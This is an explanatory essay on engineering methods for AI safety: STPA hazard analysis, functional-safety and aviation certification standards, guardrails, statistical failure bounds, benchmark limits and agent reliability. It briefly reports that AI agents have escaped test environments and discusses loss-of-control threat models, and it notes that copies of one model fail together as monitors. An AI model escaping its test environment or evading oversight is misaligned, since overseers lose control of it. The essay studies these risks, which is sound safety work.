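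Estimates of the time required vary a lot. The text-to-image analyses took a day or two each, not counting the workshops and interviews, whereas the insulin case involved monthly meetings for eight months. Mylius reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in an online service. Google concluded that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the engineers had the benefit of hindsight in seeing which defects mattered, and Google was assessing its own project.

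A better test would give similar teams the same system and the same number of hours, with some teams using STPA, some using FMEA and some only discussing the system. The organisers would choose a system whose later failures they know but the teams do not. They could then count the failures each team predicted and the false alarms it raised. Until someone does this for AI, the case for STPA rests mainly on its record in other industries and the plausibility of its findings.

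Dobbe instead worries that drawing such a diagram can fix power relations in place. At the benefits office, managers would probably commission the diagram, and they might draw the claimant as a process to control. He wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design of the system and its safeguards. That means claimants should help write the list of losses, since the rest of the analysis follows from it.

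### Language models as analysts

STPA is tedious, and a large language model could do some of the work. Mylius argues that a structured method makes this easier, because the model can answer one small question at a time and a person can check each answer. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest loss scenarios and sort them into groups, then reviewed the output themselves. They warn that using the models this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and that the scenarios they list are only candidates.

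*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that look for hazards by tracing who controls what. Such a tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", or keep no record of how it reached an answer. The paper's own tool creates a blank for every controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill in each blank or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one without explanation. If automatic checks find errors, the tool will not produce a report for distribution unless an engineer gives a written reason.

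The researchers then used STPA to derive 29 rules for the tool itself. When they had language models analyse the tool's design, a stronger pair of models recovered 26 of the rules and a weaker pair recovered 15. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke mistakes, the rules for writing an analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

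These figures call for caution because the researchers were testing their own tool and measured coverage by searching the text for certain wording, so a model could get credit for mentioning a rule without understanding it. Across models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and a longer list is not necessarily better. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an early, impressive result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. Their study shows that better models and explicit rules improve the paperwork, but it does not show whether an engineer with such a tool overlooks fewer hazards than one without it.

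### Is AI safety too focused on models?

In January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argued that the report's approach to safety had the wrong focus. The report defined a system as one or more models with additions such as an interface or a content filter, which left out the people using it. It defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs.

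Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability. A very accurate face-recognition program can be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aircraft fly safely with them because pilots get new measurements and know how to react. Whether an output is harmful depends on what happens next, so a developer cannot establish that a model is safe before anyone knows what it is for. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer a simpler model, built for the job, that engineers can analyse.

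The benefits office example supports much of this. No test of the flagging model would have revealed that suspensions began before hearings, or that the tribunal's decisions were not passed on. But Dobbe's conclusion is stronger than his argument justifies. Steel is a general-purpose material, and nobody can say that a steel bar is safe without knowing what it will hold up. Steelmakers still test their bars, and bridge designers need the results for their calculations. Similarly, a hospital and a benefits office might both need to know how often a language model invents facts, even though neither could treat that figure as proof of safety. However, a designer needs to know only a few properties of steel, while nobody has a complete list of the properties that matter in a language model, and this difference favours Dobbe.

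### Disasters that have not happened

People also disagree about whether to use these methods on unprecedented catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Mylius thinks a qualitative method is most useful here, because there are no past cases for calculating a probability. Carlucci and colleagues likewise rejected numerical risk models for loss of control. There is also no agreed way to break such an event into steps.

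STPA earned its reputation on aircraft and power stations, where people agree on what an accident is and can compare a diagram with real accidents. If a catastrophe has never happened, an analyst can draw a convincing diagram of how it would happen, and nobody can show that the diagram is wrong. A list of unsafe actions might then make a company look more careful than it is. Dobbe also complains that the International AI Safety Report does not explain how its authors chose their list of risks, and he wants more attention to harms such as inequality and environmental damage. An agency with one trained analyst might do more good by studying wrongful suspensions that are happening now.

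The disagreement matters less for the findings about governance. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to the company and studied its loss of control over its own code and infrastructure, rather than a catastrophe for society. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, so smaller failures of this kind do occur. A company that cannot say who may pause a system has a problem whether the next incident is a catastrophe or a temporary disruption for its customers.

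## Where does machine learning break existing software safety standards?

The benefits office's rule that a suspension must wait for the claimant's reply, or for 28 days after the letter arrived, would become a few lines of software. Somebody would then have to make sure those lines work. This is a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and software functions working correctly. Functional safety standards assume that people write software to a specification, but machine learning does not produce software that way.

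### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and several industries have adapted it. Engineers who follow it estimate how often a machine would cause harm without protection, decide what rate is tolerable, and design a safety function to reduce the rate to that level. The size of the required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

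| Level | Function that acts only when needed: chance that it fails when needed | Function in constant use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

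Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once every five years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which puts it at SIL 3.

Engineers can check such a figure for a valve by testing many valves, because valves wear out at random. Programs don't wear out, and a program with a mistake in it makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore lists techniques for specifying, writing and testing programs, and recommends stricter ones at higher levels. It doesn't require a calculated failure rate for software. An assessor can confirm that the programmers of a SIL 3 shut-off used the techniques recommended for SIL 3, but the belief that such programs fail less than once in 1,000 demands rests on experience and judgement.

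ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, uses three scores instead. Severity runs from 1 for light injuries to 3 for likely death. Exposure runs from 1 to 4, depending on how often a vehicle is in the situation where the fault would matter. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means the driver and other people could rarely avoid the harm. The standard's table gives the same result as adding the scores. A total of 10 puts the function at the strictest level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that could slam on the brakes on a motorway might score 3, 4 and 3, which gives level D. If at least 99% of drivers could cope with the fault, controllability would drop to 1 and the level to B.

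Adding the scores makes more sense than multiplying ranks in an FMEA. Each step in exposure or controllability stands for very roughly a factor of ten, so adding the scores is much like multiplying the underlying probabilities.

But the scores fit a population-wide decision system badly. Exposure measures how often one vehicle meets a situation, and engineers are not allowed to raise the score because the company sells ten million vehicles instead of ten thousand. For a benefits office, the number of people affected is much of the problem. Controllability would also be poor. In the earlier example, 90 of the 300 wrongly suspended claimants (30%) got their money back by appealing, whereas even the middle score for a car requires at least 90% of drivers to be able to avoid the harm.

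### From requirement to code to test

Aviation has the strictest rules for writing software. Under DO-178C, the main international standard, engineers grade software from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At levels A to C, they break each requirement into detailed ones, link those to the source code that implements them, and test the code against them. Engineers can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

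Engineers also measure how much of the program their tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every branch, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, the rule "allow a suspension if the claimant has replied or 28 days have passed" needs three test cases at level A: no reply and too few days, a reply with too few days, and no reply after 28 days. If a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the second and third cases would expose the mistake.

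### What a learned model lacks

The office's flagging model has no equivalent of that rule. Its purpose is to flag overpaid claims, but that description is too imprecise for a programmer to turn into code. If the office could specify exactly which records indicate an overpayment, it could program the rule and would not need to train a model. Instead, the past claims used in training serve as much of the specification, so a gap or bias in them becomes part of the design.

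In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why the usual checks also fail. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which people can't read or link to a requirement. Every input also exercises all the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, and coverage can't show whether engineers have tested enough. A model can also behave slightly differently on the aircraft's smaller computer than on the powerful ones that trained it. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined such gaps in 2021 so that a committee could write a standard to fill them.

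Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a model's outputs are not random and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues instead that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change a neural network's output, so nobody can safely extrapolate from the tested cases to others. He compares such a network to a calculator that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the calculator passes 120 tests, he writes, we know only that it handles those 120 cases.

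Worden's argument is too pessimistic. If someone picks the 120 cases at random from the calculations people actually do, 120 correct answers are good evidence that most of the others are right too. Those answers can't show that a particular answer is right, or that the calculator will still work when people enter larger numbers. For an ordinary calculator, we can establish both from the theory of multiplication. Worden's argument therefore applies mainly to rare errors and changed conditions, the problems safety engineers worry about most.

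### New standards for cars and machinery

The car industry first had to deal with hazards that arise without any malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that can't recognise a truck crossing its path. Engineers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including foreseeable misuse by drivers, then change the design or restrict its use. They must also keep searching for unknown dangerous situations, and they need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) treats ISO 21448 as an addition to ISO 26262 for vehicles with complex sensors such as cameras and radar.

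ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for the AI itself. Engineers must argue that the AI system is safe enough and derive its safety requirements from several sources. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists these sources: what the function must do, the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle, the range of possible inputs, desirable properties of the AI, the results of hazard analysis, and weaknesses discovered in use. Engineers then follow strict procedures for managing data and developing the model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies this approach to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and stresses that findings about the model must also inform the vehicle's design. If the vehicle needs an estimate within 5% but the model can only achieve 8% in cold weather,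 engineers may have to redesign the vehicle around the weaker estimate, for instance by keeping more charge in reserve.

For other industries, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing standards and the second with additional measures, but they have no adequate methods for the third. As a technical report, it contains guidance and no binding requirements.

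Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses, including requirements for processes, methods and system architecture. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part of TS 22440 as a project for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. BSI says it also covers how security threats can affect safety. TS 22440 was still in draft in 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period for the third part, which contains examples, on 11 April.

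### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed the most detailed replacement for tracing requirements to code. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA calls this replacement learning assurance, which means systematically finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. Engineers must also show that the model meets its requirements, works on new data and withstands disturbances.

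The developer defines the operating domain, the conditions under which the model has to work. The data must represent those conditions and be correctly labeled, and the developer must test the model on data kept separate from its training. The developer must also estimate numerically how well the model's performance carries over to new cases, and show that installing the model on the aircraft's computer doesn't reduce that performance. The developer keeps records that link each version of the model to the data and training that produced it. After an incident, engineers can use these records to find out which recordings the model was trained on, although they still can't trace an individual weight to a specific requirement.

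This is demanding, and some of it is vague. The operating domain guides the choice of data, so a badly defined domain undermines every later step. Yet according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), developers get no further guidance on how to define one.

Initially, EASA will not approve learned components at levels A or B. It limits unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers, to level D. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the view of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, that systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their decision-making. EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to explain how a system reaches its decisions, and expects them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

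The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared that September. It plans a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may run with no person present.

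SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, since 2019. It uses many of EASA's ideas and adds a separate development process for the learned component, between system design and the ordinary software work. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a first edition limited to models that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change afterwards. Engineers may use that edition only up to level C, and it doesn't cover human factors or information security.

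The first vote on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but in the autumn EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report. It thinks that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It expects them to set requirements for the finished model and provide evidence on six points:

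- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- how large an error to expect
- how confident one can be in an output
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Decades of flying support the belief that a strict process produces reliable conventional software. There is no comparable experience with learned models, so a strict process is weaker evidence that they are reliable. Regulators still need records of the process as well as tests of the finished model, because a test is only as good as its data, and an inspector can't tell from the score whether some of the test cases were also in the training set.

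The clearest practical example is a Collins Aerospace program that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins used a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the program met the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder. (Cofer works for Collins.) It was also about as easy as such a case can be. The program is at level D, where DO-178C requires neither links between requirements and source code nor coverage measurements, so Collins didn't have to link the network's weights to requirements or find a more informative measure than coverage. Engineers could presumably also compare the network's recommendations with those of the slower algorithm, which they couldn't do for a hiring system because no algorithm gives the right answer to whom a company should hire.

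### Restricting the operating domain

Bridge codes rely on measurable loads that change slowly. Critics of codes for AI argue that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, people change their behaviour in response to its decisions, some try to deceive it, and its makers keep updating it. A rule written under those conditions may preserve poor practice. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to the rules of their own industries, while its duties for hiring systems apply directly from December 2027.

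Engineers can restrict a vehicle's operating domain. A self-driving taxi might operate only in one city, below 60 km/h and when there is no snow. It can check its position, its speed and the temperature, and stop if it is about to leave the domain. Its software can be very general as long as the taxi stays within that domain.

The benefits office could try something similar and approve the flagging model only for claimants who have one employer and an income record less than 30 days old. Suppose 60,000 of its 100,000 claims a year qualify. Case workers would have to review the other 40,000, which would take 20,000 hours at half an hour each. That may be worth paying for, because the office can't refuse to process those claims the way a taxi firm can refuse a trip in the snow.

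A harder problem is that the office may not know when a claimant has left the domain. The taxi can measure the snow, but the office's data doesn't include the job loss that puts a claimant outside the domain. Someone who lost a job last week still appears there with one employer and a recent record. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a University of Pennsylvania workshop, describes a similar problem in medicine, where each new patient might differ from everyone in a model's training data.

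The developer of a large language model can't list every use in advance, but an office that installs it for one task can define that task. Generality is therefore a stronger objection to approving a model once for all purposes than to approving each use. Even so, an office that uses a language model to read claimants' letters has to define the range of letters the model could receive, which is far harder than setting limits on speed and snow for a vehicle.

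### Rules about results

A performance-based rule can stay current when developers change their techniques, and the FAA's six points are nearly such a rule. But a performance-based rule works only if someone can find out what the right answer was. After a test drive, engineers can check the recording to see whether there was a truck. The benefits office can check a sample of its decisions against payslips.

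A company that uses a model to choose whom to hire usually can't measure how many good applicants the model rejects. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants and hires the 100 with the highest scores, and 85 of them do well. The company knows that the model was wrong about 15 of the people it hired. It doesn't know how the 900 it rejected would have done, so the number of good applicants among them could be anything from 0 to 900. To estimate that number, it would have to hire some low-scoring applicants at random, which few companies would accept. It can still measure whether some groups are hired less often than others, but that figure alone doesn't show which applicants it should have hired.

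### A simple program that limits the learned one

Engineers can also put a small conventional program between a learned model and the world. At 20 metres a second, a car that takes half a second to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres

to stop. If an obstacle is closer than that, the small program brakes, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can specify this program, trace it and test every branch, so they can apply the old standards to it and rely less on the model. It does need its own way to detect obstacles. If it gets its information from the same model that failed to notice the pedestrian, the two will fail together.

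Worden thinks safety has to rest on such an enclosing guardrail. He adds that for systems that affect people's lives, the guardrail would need a model of the social world, which nobody knows how to build reliably. This may be true of a complete guardrail, but the 28-day rule needs no such model and would prevent a good deal of harm. A similar rule could cap how much of a payment the office withholds.

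Neither rule can establish whether the claimant is entitled to the money. To check that, the small program would have to make the same assessment as the model. It also has no obviously safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but stopping a payment may leave someone unable to pay rent, and continuing it may waste public money. Continuing is usually the better default, since the office can try to recover the money later.

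In hiring, a simple program can do even less. It could block each rejection by the model until a person has read the application, but that person may just agree with the model's score. Discrimination may also show up only across many decisions, so a program that inspects each rejection separately would miss it.

### When the model or the people change

All the aviation proposals start with models that stop learning before installation. If the developer changes the model or the computer it runs on, engineers work out which evidence no longer holds and repeat the relevant tests. Pan and colleagues recommend the same for AI in general. They treat each update as a repair that engineers must retest, even when the system updated itself.

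A carmaker can rerun an updated model on thousands of hours of recorded driving. This works fairly well because stopping distances don't depend on which version is installed, although other drivers may react a little differently. Job applicants respond much more to how a company selects them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a hiring model favors applications that contain the phrase "managed a team". At first, 160 of the qualified applicants and 80 of the others use the phrase, so 67% of its users are qualified. Then careers websites start recommending it. A year later, all 200 qualified applicants use it, but so do 480 of the others, and the figure falls to 29%. The company hasn't changed the model, so a rule that requires new approval only after an update would miss this drop.

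The ultrasound clinic had the same problem, because the statistic stayed the same while the scanner changed. Decision systems therefore need new approval when the data, the law or the people change, as well as when the software does. EASA (2026) similarly recommends that aviation regulators ask how an operator will detect drifting data and misuse after installation.

Deliberate deception makes old test results even less reliable. Few drivers or pedestrians try to fool a self-driving car, but a gang of benefit fraudsters could submit a few hundred small claims, see which ones the model flags, and copy the ones that get through. The benefits office can also check some unflagged claims at random. The gang can't learn to avoid those checks, however well it understands the model.

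### Slow standards

AI develops quickly, which is a fair objection to writing everything into formal standards. The aviation committee has worked since 2019 on rules for models that learn once from labelled examples, and it doesn't expect to finish even its analysis of what reinforcement learning would require until June 2027. An early code could also have done harm by carrying over the coverage rule from ordinary software, which developers of neural networks could have met with a single test.

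Standards bodies have limited how long a poor rule can survive by publishing documents that expire. A publicly available specification such as ISO/PAS 8800 lasts three years, and ISO can renew it once, then must replace or withdraw it. However, companies may hesitate to invest in following a document that might soon be withdrawn.

The objection is also weaker for many systems already in use. The American health score and the benefits office's flagging model both learned from past records, and they are much closer to the systems the aviation committee is writing about than to a language model. If the office replaced its model with a language model that the supplier updates every few months, it would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep the old version running until the office had tested the new one on past claims for which it holds payslips.

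## Can the chance of a harmful failure be measured?

Suppose the benefits office tests a new version of its model on 300 past claims, picked at random from those with payslips, and the model gets every one right. The model may still make mistakes, but the office can work out how high the error rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If the model gets each claim wrong with probability p, and the claims are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

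(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean claims the bound is 1%, because a model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the rate is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the office had reason to believe before the test.

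If the office decides a million claims a year, a bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 wrong decisions. To lower that to 100, the office would have to check 30,000 claims and find no errors, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour per claim.

### A billion hours

Some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing ten copies at once cuts the time to about 34,000 years.

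*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure.

As a shortcut, engineers can fix bugs as they find them and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after researchers removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

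Systems that run slowly in use but quickly in tests are an exception. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't speed up the flight. If a program gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure at the target rate in about 1.3 years. The benefits office is closer to this case, since it could run its model on a million old claims overnight. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers also have to find out whether each answer is correct. At the office, checking one answer against the payslips takes half an hour, so the number of answers it can check limits its testing.

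In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered testing, projected improvement, redundant designs and good engineering practice. They concluded that even combined, these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the required dependability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the conclusion still held. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator and the program that checked the test results were correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels, also recognises the difficulty.

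Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate testing can confirm depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They complain that readers credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Neither pair of researchers showed that failure rates are unmeasurable in general, and a benefits office that wants fewer than 1 wrongful suspension in 1,000 can test whether its system meets that target.

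### Robotaxi miles

Deaths on American roads are rare enough to cause the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without a death according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

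Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has nearly covered the distance. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the proof that RAND described.

More common types of crash provide better evidence. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A fleet that averaged 8 such crashes over this distance, still 86% fewer than human drivers, would have only about a 4% chance of having 3 or fewer.

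The comparison with human drivers is less certain because Waymo made it, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has undergone peer review. Quartz also reports analysts' caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin.

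All this evidence came from cars already in service, so it doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock. It fits an option Littlewood and Strigini describe, in which a regulator sets a less strict requirement for a system's early life and admits that this is a political decision about acceptable risk.

### Claims that fail together

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, which is often false for decision systems. Suppose the benefits agency checks 10,000 claims, 100 from each of 100 local offices, and finds no errors. The rule gives a bound of 0.03%. But claims from one office resemble each other, because many of the claimants work for the same few employers. If the model misreads one payslip from an employer, it will probably misread the others from that employer too.

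Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error on one claim says nothing about the others in the group, and 1 if the whole group is right or wrong together. With groups of m claims, the test is worth roughly

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent claims. If ρ is 0.05, the 10,000 claims count as 10,000 / 5.95, or about 1,700, and the bound rises to about 0.18%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 200 and the bound is 1.5%. The formula is only approximate for rare errors, and the agency can't estimate ρ from a clean test because there are no errors to compare. It would have to borrow a figure from an earlier model that did make mistakes.

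Pan and colleagues used reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019 to count how often each company's cars left autonomous mode each month. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this extra variation, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change.

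The local offices also share one model. If each of the 100 offices instead had a case worker with a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, on average one would misread it, and comparison with the other 99 offices could expose the mistake. If one model decides for every office and has the same 1% chance of error, the average is still one office in error, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong at once. A second copy of the model is a poor check, because AI agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

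The bound can stop holding when the mix of claimants changes. Suppose nobody in the test had two jobs, but a year later 2% of claimants do, and the model gets 10% of their claims wrong. Those errors alone add up to an overall error rate of 0.2%, more than six times the original bound of 0.03%.

Unrecorded harms have a similar effect. A robotaxi crash leaves damage and usually a report, while a wrongly suspended claimant may borrow money from a relative without reporting the error. If the agency learns of only a fraction d of its errors, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If d is one in ten and the agency knows of no errors in 10,000 independent decisions, it can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. The agency can estimate d only by checking decisions that nobody complained about.

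### What a benchmark score measures

AI developers usually report performance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent that passes 98% of a safety benchmark does not necessarily fail 2% of the time in use. The benchmark's designer chose its mix of tasks, and customers may use the agent for a different mix. The score may also be too pessimistic because the designer picked unusually hard cases, or too optimistic because the developer trained the model on some of the answers.

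Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass and failure rates, and that 81% covered only risks researchers had already identified. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

They suggest partly correcting for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. By this formula, about 1 in 90,000 requests would be an unrefused request about self-harm, and about 1 in 110 would be an unrefused request for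 sexual content. (The paper's table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The model failed to refuse sexual requests about 7 times as often as self-harm requests on the benchmark, but the estimated number of unrefused sexual requests in real conversations is about 800 times as high.

This still doesn't measure the rate of harm. It depends on the test requests being as easy to refuse as real ones, and on the recorded conversations resembling those of the model's other users. An answer to a harmful request may also hurt nobody. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the damage.

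Averages can also hide the most important failures. Boston and colleagues give the example of an auditing agent with 87% average accuracy that does well on routine work but fails on complex cases. If 90% of cases are routine and the agent gets 95% of those right, it could reach 87% overall while getting only 15% of the complex cases right.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of general research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the agents' software tools fail at random.

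They calculated twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measured consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The metric separates an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a manager can assign those tasks to a person.

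Predictability depends on whether an agent's stated confidence is useful. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them. Its confidence is well calibrated, meaning correct on average, but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. On the GAIA benchmark, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures did not improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

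Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models still performed well when tools broke, but many remained sensitive to rewording, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score so that good averages on other measures could not offset a rare disaster.

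These measurements are better suited to comparing agents than to predicting how often one will fail in service. Earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If an agent passed all five attempts at each task, and all 130 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its failure rate. Because attempts at the same task are far from independent, counting each set of five as one attempt gives a more cautious bound of about 11%, which applies only to tasks like those 26. A language model judged the violations, and its mistakes also affect the results.

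### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

Testing a model also can't directly measure harms that depend on what other people do with it. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents they have never seen, by combining estimates for the events that would lead to them. Touzet and colleagues adapt such methods to advanced AI. In their approach, an analyst writes out the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely each step is and how much damage would result.

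Here is a made-up example. Each year, ten criminal groups ask an AI agent to help them break into the benefits agency's payment system. The agent helps 20% of them, 5% of those get in, and the agency's backups fail in 10% of the break-ins:

10 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

This is one serious outage a century. If each outage leaves 100,000 families without a week's money, an average of 1,000 families a year lose a week's money.

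But the steps depend on one another. A group that can break into the payment system may also be able to sabotage the backups. If the backups fail in 60% of break-ins instead of 10%, the agency should expect an outage about every 17 years. Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on what happened in earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues report that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies.

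The probabilities are also uncertain. Suppose the experts think each of the three could be three times too high or too low. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each probability from its range, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, about 90% of the results fall between one outage in 670 years and one in 15. If the experts are too optimistic about all three, the rate could be 27 times the central estimate, or about one outage every four years.

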